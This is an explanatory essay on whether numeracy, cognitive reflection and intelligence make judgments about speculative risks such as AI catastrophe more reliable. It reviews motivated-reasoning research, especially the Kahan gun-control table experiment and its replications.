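# Does greater reasoning ability make judgments about speculative risks more reliable?

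## Reasoning ability, bias and risks that cannot yet be checked

Psychologists measure reasoning ability, or skill at working through problems, with tests of numeracy, cognitive reflection or intelligence. People who score well tend to make better decisions about everyday matters such as money and health. The effect of reasoning ability on judgments about contested questions is less clear, since a capable person can use the same skill to defend an opinion. Its effect is least clear for speculative risks, which are possible harms with no record of similar events and no outcome that will soon show who was right.

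One example is the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one group of well-informed people gave a median chance of 20% that this will happen by 2100, while another gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Both groups included able people, and they had access to much the same facts. At least one of the two estimates must be a poor guide to the danger, and bad arithmetic is an unlikely reason, so ability alone evidently does not make such estimates reliable.

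### What the tests measure

Numeracy is the ability and readiness to use numbers and probabilities correctly. In *The numeric understanding measures*, Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023) looked for a single question that could replace a whole numeracy test. They chose one about a five-sided die, numbered 1 to 5: on average, how many of 150 throws will show an odd number? Three of the five sides are odd, so the answer is 90. Of their 600 online participants, 48% got it right.

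Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer before accepting it. It is tested with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. If a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, the hammer seems to cost $30 but actually costs $15. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) put this question to some 4,400 people, of whom 67% wrote 30 and 26% wrote 15. The researchers had disagreed about whether such questions measure anything besides mathematics. Scores on them correlated strongly, at 0.75, with scores on ordinary mathematics questions. But the trick questions were better than the ordinary ones at predicting people's beliefs (about the paranormal, for instance), their patience, and their answers to trick questions without numbers. When the researchers told people which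 answers were wrong and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so some of the people who had failed could do the sums but had not stopped to check.

Intelligence tests measure reasoning more broadly. In Raven's progressive matrices, a common one, people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern that has no numbers or words. People who score high on one of all these tests tend to score high on the others, and the tests sometimes share questions. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a 2013 working paper by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues that started much of the research on this subject, included all three questions of the original cognitive reflection test in its numeracy scale, so its results about "numeracy" are partly results about reflection.

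Open-mindedness is a disposition, and people with high reasoning ability can have little of it. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) measure it with a questionnaire. Agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", for example, lowers the score. The scores predict performance on a wide range of reasoning problems, usually even after accounting for intelligence. They do not predict who avoids myside bias, the habit of producing or judging arguments in a way that favours one's own position. Stanovich and Toplak find this disconcerting because avoiding that bias is close to what open-mindedness means.

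The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* revisits the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts specialize in the subject of a forecast but may never have had a prediction scored, while superforecasters have excellent records in forecasting tournaments but may know little about the subject. Neither qualification directly measures reasoning ability, so comparing the two groups gives only indirect evidence about it.

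### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The standard account, Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes this directional goal from an accuracy goal, which is the wish to reach the right answer, whatever it is. Kunda argued that either goal affects which memories, rules and methods a person brings to the problem.

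Wanting to be accurate often improves people's judgments. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information than other participants did.

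Kunda argues that people with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like. They need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memories for supporting evidence. A student who wants to expect good results will recall past successes more readily than failures, without noticing that they are being selective. If the student can't find supporting evidence, they have to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

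On Kunda's account, people can believe what they want only as far as they can build a case for it. Someone who is better at building cases may therefore be able to justify more of what they want to believe. The account allows for this but doesn't imply it, because the same skill also makes it easier to notice when a case is weak, including one's own.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the goal of being accurate and the goal of reaching a preferred conclusion (a "directional" goal) as separate quantities, so a person may badly want to know the truth about AI risk and also badly want the truth to be reassuring. Researchers usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

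It is hard to show that people reject evidence because of their wishes or loyalties rather than their prior beliefs, meaning what they thought likely before seeing it. A doctor who reads a single small study in which antibiotics made bacterial infections worse will rightly suspect the study, and prior belief is enough to explain why. Critics made this objection to the early research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) raise it again for more recent work in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They argue that if able people resist unwelcome data more than others do, they may be relying more heavily on what they already believed, and group loyalty may have nothing to do with it.

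### Scoring a forecast

Silverstein and colleagues also asked their participants what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. About half chose the right reading, that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Calibration applies the same idea to a forecaster's record. It is how closely the forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who says 30% on many occasions is well calibrated if the event follows on about 30% of them.

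The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy more fully. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result; then average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on ten days and it rains on three of them:

Squared errors: 3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 1.47 + 0.63 = 2.10

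Brier score: 2.10 ÷ 10 = 0.21

Despite perfect calibration, this forecaster does only slightly better than someone who says 50% every day, who would score 0.25. A forecaster who said 100% on the three wet days and 0% on the seven dry ones would also be perfectly calibrated, but would get the best possible score, 0. Calibration does not measure how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones.

All of this depends on having outcomes, preferably many. A speculative risk may have only one, and that outcome may be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If 2100 arrives without an AI catastrophe, people who put the risk at 20% will have given that outcome an 80% chance, and people who put it at 0.12% will have given it 99.88%. An observer who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should then give the lower one a probability of only about 56% (0.9988 ÷ (0.9988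 + 0.8)), a small change after more than seventy years. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late for anyone to use.

Researchers therefore look for things they can check sooner. One is whether a person's estimates are coherent. For example, the chance of an event within a year cannot exceed its chance within five years. Silverstein and colleagues found that more numerate people tended to break rules of this sort less often. That is an advantage, but a person can coherently hold either 20% or 0.12%. Researchers also ask about smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The answer may well be known within a decade or two.

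A third option is to trust people with good records on short-range questions, but it is unknown how far that trust should extend to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists as an open question whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold systematically different views on existential risk.

### Three meanings of "more reliable"

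The claim that reasoning ability makes judgments more reliable could mean that more able people are more accurate on average, are less biased, or agree more closely with each other. A simple example with invented numbers can distinguish these meanings.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and everyone sees evidence that supports the true one. Less able people get it right 60% of the time when the truth suits their views and 40% of the time when it does not. The gap between those figures, here 20 percentage points, is the congeniality effect. More able people might do any of the following (the averages assume that the truth suits people half the time):

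| Group | Right when the truth suits them | Right when it does not | Average | Congeniality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| More able: ability corrects bias | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| More able: ability adds accuracy and leaves bias alone | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| More able: ability amplifies bias | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |

The more able group has higher average accuracy in every case, even in the 80/40 pattern, where its bias has doubled. More able people can therefore be both more accurate and more biased, and readers cannot distinguish the patterns from a study that reports only average accuracy.

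A good average also gives little assurance about a single question. Under the 80/40 pattern, if the specialists in a field all lean one way and the truth lies the other way, they are right 40% of the time, the same as everyone else. With a speculative risk, nobody can yet tell whether the truth lies on the side the specialists lean towards.

In the 80/60 pattern, the gap stays at 20 points, but bias grows slightly when measured by odds. The more able group's odds of a right answer are 2.7 times as high when the truth is congenial, compared with 2.25 times for the less able group. Careful studies check both scales, as Stagnaro and colleagues did.

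Studies have found each of the three patterns. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* cites some in which more numerate people fitted their judgments to their attitudes more than less numerate people did, some in which they did so less, and some that found no clear difference.

Two opposed camps can agree and both be wrong. When they read the same evidence, the correct answer suits only one of them, and the congeniality effect is the difference between the camps in the share of people who answer correctly. If only 30% of each camp answered correctly, there would be no congeniality effect, but most people on each side would be wrong. Similarly, the closeness of experts' and superforecasters' views on smaller AI harms is not in itself evidence that either group is right.

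People can also continue to disagree without any bias. If the forecasters who gave 20% and 0.12% see the same new finding, and both correctly conclude that it doubles the odds of catastrophe, their estimates should rise to 33% and 0.24%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 33.

### Poor comprehension or protecting one's standing

Kahan and colleagues compared two explanations for why the public keeps arguing about risks when good evidence is available.

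According to the science comprehension thesis, most people misjudge risks because they know little science and rely on fast intuition. They overestimate vivid dangers and pay too much attention to evidence for views they favour. If this is right, people who are good with numbers should be less influenced by their politics. Their congeniality effect should be smaller, and in the ideal case zero, which is the 80/80 pattern.

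Their alternative is the identity-protective cognition thesis, which holds that on some issues a factual belief shows which group a person belongs to. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a citizen whose opinion the group rejects can lose the trust of friends, and sometimes work. It therefore makes sense for each person to side with the group, even though everyone is worse off when a whole society reasons this way. People with greater reasoning ability are under the same pressure and are better at finding support for the group's position.

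This second thesis predicts the 80/40 pattern. Careful reasoning takes effort, and people make the effort only when they see some advantage in it. When a quick reading of the data gives a welcome but wrong answer, able people accept it and do about as badly as everyone else, but if the quick reading is unwelcome, they keep working until they find the mistake. This hypothesis, called motivated numeracy, holds that numerate people use their skill selectively and so are the most biased on contested questions. Neither thesis predicts the 80/60 pattern, in which able people do better whether or not the quick answer is welcome, and are exactly as biased as everyone else.

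Kahan and colleagues stress that opinions rarely signal group membership in this way. Americans do not divide along political lines over antibiotics or mobile phone radiation, and on such questions greater reasoning ability should improve people's judgments. Identity protection can therefore explain disagreement about AI catastrophe only to the extent that people's opinions about it signal which group they belong to.

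Stanovich and Toplak suggest a different reason why judgments about speculative risks may be unreliable. They argue that myside bias occurs in what they call distal beliefs, which neither experience nor expert consensus can directly confirm, such as the belief that drug companies make excessive profits. A forecast of extinction is similar in that nobody can confirm it yet, but it is a claim of fact, while the belief about drug companies depends partly on values.

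Kahan and colleagues tested their two theses with a table of invented data on gun control. The most numerate participants split most sharply along political lines. Other researchers have been trying to replicate the result since.

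## The gun-control experiment and its replications

Kahan and colleagues ran their experiment online in April and May 2013 with 1,111 American adults recruited by the polling firm YouGov. Each participant answered one question about a small table of invented results. The researchers posted a draft of their paper that September, and *Behavioural Public Policy* published it in 2017. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, people often describe the paper's main result as the strongest evidence that better reasoners are more biased on political questions.

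### A table that misleads quick readers

Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. In the story, researchers gave the cream to one group of patients but not to another, and after two weeks they counted the rashes that had got better or worse. One version of the table looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

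Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than people who didn't, or more likely to get worse. The two groups differ in size, so the way to answer is to work out proportions:

With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298 ≈ 75% got better

Without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128 ≈ 84% got better

The patients who used the cream did worse.

Most people don't do the division. Some compare the two numbers in the top row, 223 users who improved and 75 who got worse, and conclude that the cream works. They ignore the untreated patients, most of whom also improved. Others compare the two numbers in the left-hand column, 223 people who improved with the cream and 107 who improved without it, and overlook that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the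 same wrong answer.

The other participants saw the same four numbers in a story about a city government considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were now cities with and without such a ban, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had gone up or down over the following year.

Each story also had a version with the column headings swapped, which reverses the right answer but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. One gun table therefore supports the view that bans reduce crime, and the other supports the view that they increase it. If Democrats do better on one table and Republicans on the other, the difficulty of the arithmetic cannot explain the difference.

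The researchers combined each person's party and ideology into a single scale. They assumed that liberal Democrats would welcome evidence that a ban reduces crime and that conservative Republicans would welcome evidence that it increases crime. They measured numeracy with a nine-question test, on which the average score was 3.7.

### Who got it right

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Numeracy improved performance on the skin-cream problem, but mostly near the top of the scale. Among people in the upper half, who got at least four numeracy questions right, 48% read the table correctly. Among those who got seven or more right, roughly the top tenth, 75% did. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well.

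On the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly. To see why, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had seven right answers on the numeracy test with people who had three. The table below gives the predicted advantage of the more numerate person, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| Participant | When the right answer suited their politics | When it did not |
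|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | 21 (± 16) | 3 (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |

Numeracy helped both sides mainly when the correct conclusion was welcome, so the congeniality effect was larger among more numerate people. Among those with three right answers on the numeracy test, partisans who liked the correct conclusion were 25 percentage points (± 10) more likely to reach it than partisans who disliked it. Among those with seven right answers, the gap was 45 points (± 14). Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (whether the conclusion is welcome) depends on another (numeracy).

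This is the 80/40 pattern that motivated numeracy predicts. When the right answer favored their side, less numerate partisans did much worse than numerate ones. The two groups would have done equally well if partisans had been picking their side's answer without looking at the numbers, a possibility Kahan and colleagues also considered.

Kahan and colleagues were surprised that a person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points (± 12) more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime. They suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail. If so, this expectation influenced answers about as much as party loyalty did among the less numerate.

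The evidence about very numerate people is thin. About 110 participants had seven or more right answers, and only about half of those would have seen a gun table. Dividing that half by politics and by version of the table leaves roughly 14 people in each group. The model also uses everyone else's answers, but its estimate is still imprecise. The congeniality effect was 20 points larger among the more numerate than among the less numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. The model's term for this difference has a z-statistic of 2.17, compared with the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The researchers also chose a curved relationship between numeracy and accuracy after looking at plots of the data, which is reasonable but makes it easier to fit a chance pattern. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

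### Early attempts to repeat it

A replication supports motivated numeracy only if it shows that the congeniality effect grows with numeracy. Published summaries sometimes fail to distinguish this from reproducing the congeniality effect alone. For example, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they mean the congeniality effect. They found no sign that it was larger among more numerate people.

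Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported an early failure to replicate the result in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. They gave students several problems each and found that the students were biased in general, but that the more numerate were not especially biased. When students had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than the others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman concluded that numerate people are biased when they come up with an answer but not when they evaluate the reasons for it.

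Kahan and Ellen Peters, another author of the original study, disputed the claim of a failed replication in a working paper titled *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*. According to Connor and colleagues, Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result, although a replication by a different laboratory would be more persuasive.

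The psychologist Mark Brandt criticized the student study in a guest post on Kahan's website. The study had only 66 participants, of whom 1% were conservative, and students probably differ less in numeracy than the general public does. Giving each student several problems helps measure differences between problems, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of conservatives and people with low numeracy. Brandt thought the work on competing interpretations was useful, but that readers learned "not much" from the study as a test of motivated numeracy.

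Larger studies followed. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) gave six tables each to 1,202 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The topics included gun control, welfare, climate change and the health insurance law known as Obamacare. For each person, two correct answers suited liberals, two suited conservatives and two had nothing to do with politics. Numerate participants did better on every kind of problem. Participants also did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this congeniality effect did not depend on numeracy.

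Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their tables were flawed because comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer. Motivated numeracy depends on the quick answer being wrong, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. The study is therefore good evidence that numerate people are about as biased as others on ordinary tables, but weaker evidence about their bias on tables designed to mislead.

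Connor and colleagues kept the original numbers but changed the topic to a strict entry policy for immigrants. The data showed that the policy increased radicalization in one version and decreased it in the other. Most of the 746 participants were British. Only 43% answered correctly (46% of those with above-average numeracy and 40% of those with below-average numeracy). Political outlook affected which version people got right, but this effect was not significantly larger among more numerate people (p = 0.72 on one measure of political outlook and 0.87 on another).

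That study could easily have missed a modest interaction. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford that many. Their numeracy test had seven questions and an average score of 5.4, so it could not distinguish well among able people. Participants also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it. Connor and colleagues point out that numerate people with opposing views did not agree more than others did, either.

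In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) specified their study publicly in advance, which left less room to adjust the analysis after seeing the results. Stagnaro and colleagues classify the replication's results as mixed. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) list the replication among the studies in which people did better when the right answer suited their ideology.

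Nurse and Grant clearly replicated the effect in Australia, where they gave 504 people a version of the task about human-caused climate change. As in the original study, the most numerate participants were the most polarized. Stagnaro and colleagues count this as the only successful replication by an independent team, alongside six papers that failed to find the effect and three with mixed results. Connor and colleagues give a more favourable list, which adds three experiments on firearms regulation by Khanna and Sood and a study of 1,347 people by Washburn and Skitka. The lists may differ partly because the two teams used different criteria for a replication.

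### A sample that both sides accepted

In their general response to the failed replications, Kahan and his co-authors argued that a test of motivated numeracy needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that other researchers had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

This objection is reasonable. Testing whether the congeniality effect grows with numeracy requires liberals and conservatives at both high and low levels of numeracy, and many more participants than showing that the effect exists. Half of Baker and colleagues' participants were liberal and fewer than a third were conservative, and the group as a whole was more numerate than Kahan's. But the objection also applies to the successful Australian replication, which had 504 participants from another country.

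Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet it. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people from the AmeriSpeak panel, about twice as many as in the original experiment. The panel's operator selects households at random from a list meant to cover the whole country, rather than relying on volunteers who find a survey website. Before starting, the researchers registered their plan and asked one of the original study's authors, who agreed that the panel was representative enough.

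Each participant received one of five political topics at random: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test, and read a table that compared cities with and without a particular policy. The table used the same four numbers as the original experiment, so both shortcuts still gave the wrong answer.

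People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. That advantage hardly varied with numeracy, changing by 0.2 percentage points for each step up the researchers' numeracy scale (p = 0.94). Each step raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the right answer was welcome and 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. In the original experiment, numeracy had helped partisans little when the right answer was unwelcome.

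The result was much the same for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. It also held when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between numeracy and accuracy, as Kahan and colleagues had done.

On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned against the original finding. A congenial answer raised accuracy by 19.2 points among people with below-median numeracy. Among people above the median, it raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. But the interaction between numeracy and congeniality was not significant (p = 0.089), and only about 470 people saw each topic. Taxation was the one topic where the results resembled the original finding, and that interaction was not significant either (p = 0.069). Two weak results in opposite directions are not good evidence that numeracy reduces bias about guns and increases it about taxes.

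Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether people's prior beliefs about the policy were hiding an interaction between numeracy and political identity. People were 6.1 points more accurate when the right answer agreed with their prior beliefs. After the researchers accounted for this, political identity still made a difference of 8.1 points, only slightly less than before. Numeracy did not change the influence of political identity or prior beliefs.

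This study's result deserves more weight than the earlier ones, including the original, because no other study of the gun-control task has a comparable combination of sample, size and advance planning. It did not include a politically neutral problem, such as the one about skin cream, so it cannot show whether numerate people would have done even better on that kind of problem.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), a smaller study, did find an interaction between numeracy and attitudes. More numerate people's answers matched their attitudes more closely than other people's did. But this happened with the skin rash problem as well as the crime problem, and the two interactions were not significantly different. Because few people's standing among their friends depends on their view of a skin cream, the finding gives little support to the idea that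 numerate people are protecting a political identity. It does support the idea that they sometimes rely more on what they already think.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If motivated numeracy is correct, numerate people do well on tables whose correct answer they welcome because they dislike the quick answer and go on to do the division. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, examined people's reasons for their answers to find out whether this happens. Their three studies had 2,799 participants in total, and all used invented research on gun control.

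In the first two studies, people were more often right when the data suited their views. This bias was unrelated to numeracy or effort, though each made correct reasoning more likely. People gave these extra correct answers for the wrong reasons, not because they analyzed the statistics better.

This could happen with the original numbers. Suppose the table lists 223 cities with a ban where crime rose and 75 where it fell, against 107 and 21 without a ban. Crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without, so the data support the ban. A supporter of gun control who dislikes the quick answer might look around the table, notice that 75 is more than 21, and stop there. The conclusion would be correct, but comparing those two counts takes no skill with proportions and is invalid, because more than twice as many cities had a ban.

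This would explain why numerate people are no more biased than others. Anyone can look for a convenient number, so the bias increases right answers by about the same amount at every level of numeracy.

McKenna and Dunning found that forced guessing did not explain the pattern. People could also have been supporting their side without regard to the data, but in the third study, the reasons they gave had some influence on their judgments across several scenarios, which suggests that they took those reasons at least partly seriously. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

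McKenna and Dunning call this behaviour "expressive rationalization". Kahan and colleagues had argued that siding with one's group is rational for the individual. People may well have an incentive to do so, but McKenna and Dunning's results suggest that they do it by using whatever argument is at hand, and that skilled reasoners are no better at this than others.

### Making the table easier to read

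Baker and colleagues tested whether easier arithmetic would reduce the bias, as it should if people fall back on their politics because the arithmetic is hard. In their easiest version of the skin cream problem, 20 of 30 patients improved with the cream and 15 of 30 without it, and the table included the totals. The political problems were simplified in the same way. Accuracy rose, but the congeniality effect remained about as large. Participants spent an average of a minute on each problem, so most were probably not answering at random.

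Gustafsson and colleagues tried giving people more direct help in two experiments, with 974 and 1,004 British participants. In the political problem, participants had to judge whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. The researchers measured ideology with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to crime, morality and tradition. In their main analysis, they compared people with especially high and low scores. Everyone attempted the same problem twice, the second time with help.

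To help participants, the first experiment gave them a written explanation that went through the whole calculation and gave the resulting percentages. It reduced the bias only slightly. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many people did not read it properly, since they faced no penalty for a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, they put the percentages directly into the table. The share of correct answers on the prayer-room problem changed as follows:

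| Score on authoritarianism | What the table showed | Counts only | With percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Extremism rose (welcome) | 64% | 64% |
| High | Extremism fell (unwelcome) | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Extremism fell (welcome) | 66% | 87% |
| Low | Extremism rose (unwelcome) | 47% | 74% |

Among people with high scores, the congeniality effect fell from 33 points to 2. Among people with low scores, it fell from 19 to 13, because they improved on both versions. So people accepted an unwelcome conclusion when they could read it directly from the page. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The groups were also small, since only 171 people with high or low scores worked on the prayer-room problem.

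It is not obvious why the percentages worked when Baker and colleagues' simple numbers had not. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that even with simple numbers, people have to realize that they need proportions and then choose the right ones. Putting the percentages in the table removes both steps. This doesn't change people's reasoning ability, but it gives them fewer chances to make mistakes that favor the conclusion they prefer.

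Neither experiment found that numerate people were more biased, but the results do resemble another part of Kahan's. In the first experiment, highly numerate people were right 89% of the time about skin cream and 68% of the time about prayer rooms. In the second, the figures were 85% and 75%. Less numerate people did no worse on the political problem than on the skin-cream one. Politics seems to have reduced the advantage of being numerate without making numerate people lean more towards their own side. Highly numerate people were still far more accurate than the less numerate, who were right less than half the time about prayer rooms.

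### News stories and cognitive reflection

The original argument was about careful thinking in general, but a numeracy test measures skill with numbers. Some researchers have therefore studied cognitive reflection and used news stories in place of tables.

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the UK. Participants favoured messages that suited their views, on both political and non-political topics. The link between this bias and cognitive reflection was probably small. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.

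An earlier experiment on news headlines points the other way. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022) separately measures how well people distinguish true headlines from false ones and how readily they call a headline true. Without time pressure, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection had a somewhat stronger partisan bias in how readily they called headlines true. The estimate was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22, so the evidence is weak. These people were also better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, and this advantage was larger for headlines that went against their politics.

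Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) found the largest differences between topics in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*. They gave a difficult news quiz to broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the UK, and measured reasoning ability with a short version of Raven's matrices, a visual pattern test. People with higher scores judged the news more accurately whether or not the right answer suited their opinions, but across all the topics they were about as biased as everyone else. The bias was also large, and ability mattered as much as bias only when comparing people who were very low on both the test and education with people who were very high on both.

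The exception was a set of questions on science and public health, which included conspiracy theories. On these, more education made people more biased but not more accurate. The researchers also let everyone revise their answers after seeing an imperfect but informative report on the correct answers. On the science questions, people with higher test scores showed more bias in how they revised.

Cefala and colleagues attribute this to the strength of people's opinions. Their model predicts that ability helps unless able people hold stronger opinions than others, as they did on the science topic. On this account, able people may be more biased because they care more about the subject, rather than because of their reasoning skill. The same could happen with any speculative risk that attracts highly educated people with firm views.

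### What a table cannot test

Most of the results from the table task fit the 80/60 pattern, in which ability improves accuracy without changing bias. The best evidence is Stagnaro and colleagues' study, and McKenna and Dunning found the same pattern with a similar number of people. The original experiment and the Australian one remain evidence for the 80/40 pattern, and ability may still amplify bias on some topics or in some populations. But motivated numeracy has not held up as a general rule about political questions. There is also little support for the idea that ability removes bias, since numerate partisans disagree about a given table roughly as much as less numerate ones do.

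The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the table task requires the skill that a numeracy test measures. Someone who can work out what percentage 223 is of 298 has an advantage. No similar calculation gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a person who is good at proportions may be no better at judging which arguments about it are sound.

The task also requires a right answer. Connor and colleagues contrast it with research on how people perceive the risks of new technologies such as nanoparticles, where even experts often cannot say exactly how to weigh the dangers against the benefits. Two people who emphasize different considerations can then reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Researchers can count the errors people make in reading a table and see which side those errors favour, but they can rarely do this with judgments about a speculative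 risk.

The question in the experiment is also narrower than the one people face when they judge a risk. Participants were asked what a set of numbers showed, and a sensible person could answer correctly while still doubting that gun bans work, since one invented study is little reason to abandon an opinion. Baker and colleagues suspect that some participants confused the two questions and reported what they believed about the world. Either way, a correct answer does not show whether the person weighed the evidence properly.

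Finally, the experimenter supplies all the evidence in a table of four numbers, so participants have almost no room to choose what to read, whom to trust or when to stop looking. Outside the laboratory, people make those choices, and wanting a particular answer can influence each of them.

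## Intelligence and one-sided argument

Judging a speculative risk mostly involves thinking of reasons and weighing other people's arguments. Psychologists have studied both since the 1980s, and they generally find that more intelligent people argue more thoroughly but are no less one-sided.

### Listing reasons

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve experiments from the 1980s on how people think through public issues. In one, 20 high school students considered either school funding or a nuclear freeze and the danger of world war. Each student gave a quick yes-or-no answer to a question about the issue and then listed their thoughts. They were told to show good thinking about the issue, not to persuade anyone. On average, they gave 3.5 reasons for their own side and 0.7 for the other. Perkins had chosen issues on which common knowledge supplies plenty of arguments both ways,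 so the imbalance was not due to a shortage of arguments.

An interviewer then pressed the students for more reasons, using general questions that gave no hints about the issue itself. Perkins also gave the students a short written IQ test, and later compared the same test with the arguments of 99 university students who had worked without prompts. The correlations between IQ and the number of reasons were:

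| Participants | Reasons for their own side | Reasons for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| High school students, before prompting | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| High school students, after prompting | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| University students, no prompting | 0.37 | −0.08 |

None of the correlations in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Without prompting, more intelligent students thought of more reasons for their own side but no more for the other side, which made their arguments longer and more lopsided. The result from 20 students could easily be due to chance, but the result from 99 students makes a positive correlation above about 0.1 unlikely. In another group of 36 high school students, IQ had no significant relationship with either kind of reason, and Perkins could not explain why.

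People readily considered the other side when prompted. When Perkins's team asked another 20 students for as many reasons as possible on both sides, the number of opposing reasons rose from 0.8 to 2.0. The interviewer's more persistent questions added 4.9 opposing reasons, which roughly balanced the two sides. A four-week course that taught students to look for opposing reasons also increased the number they gave, while a year of debating classes added reasons only for the student's own side.

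Balanced lists did little to change opinions. Only 3 of the 20 students the interviewer questioned reversed their position. The more intelligent students were less likely to change their confidence, and tended to finish more sure of their original view. A student may have good reasons for keeping a view after hearing the objections, but the experiment provides no evidence that an intelligent person who can list arguments on both sides has given weight to the opposing ones.

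### Judging a dangerous car

Myside bias also affects how people judge evidence that someone else supplies. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, American students read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They were told that the US Department of Transportation was considering a ban, and 78% supported it. Other students read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, which Germany was considering banning. Only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The statistics were real figures for the Explorer. Each student saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency and correct for it. Students above the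 median in intelligence showed the same bias as students below it.

Bias may not explain all of that 27-point gap, since a person might feel less entitled to recommend a ban in someone else's country. But other tasks gave similar results. In experiments by Paul Klaczynski and colleagues, people criticized flawed studies whose conclusions they either liked or disliked. As in the 80/60 pattern, those with greater verbal ability wrote better criticism of both kinds of study, but they were harsher on the unwelcome ones by as wide a margin as other participants were.

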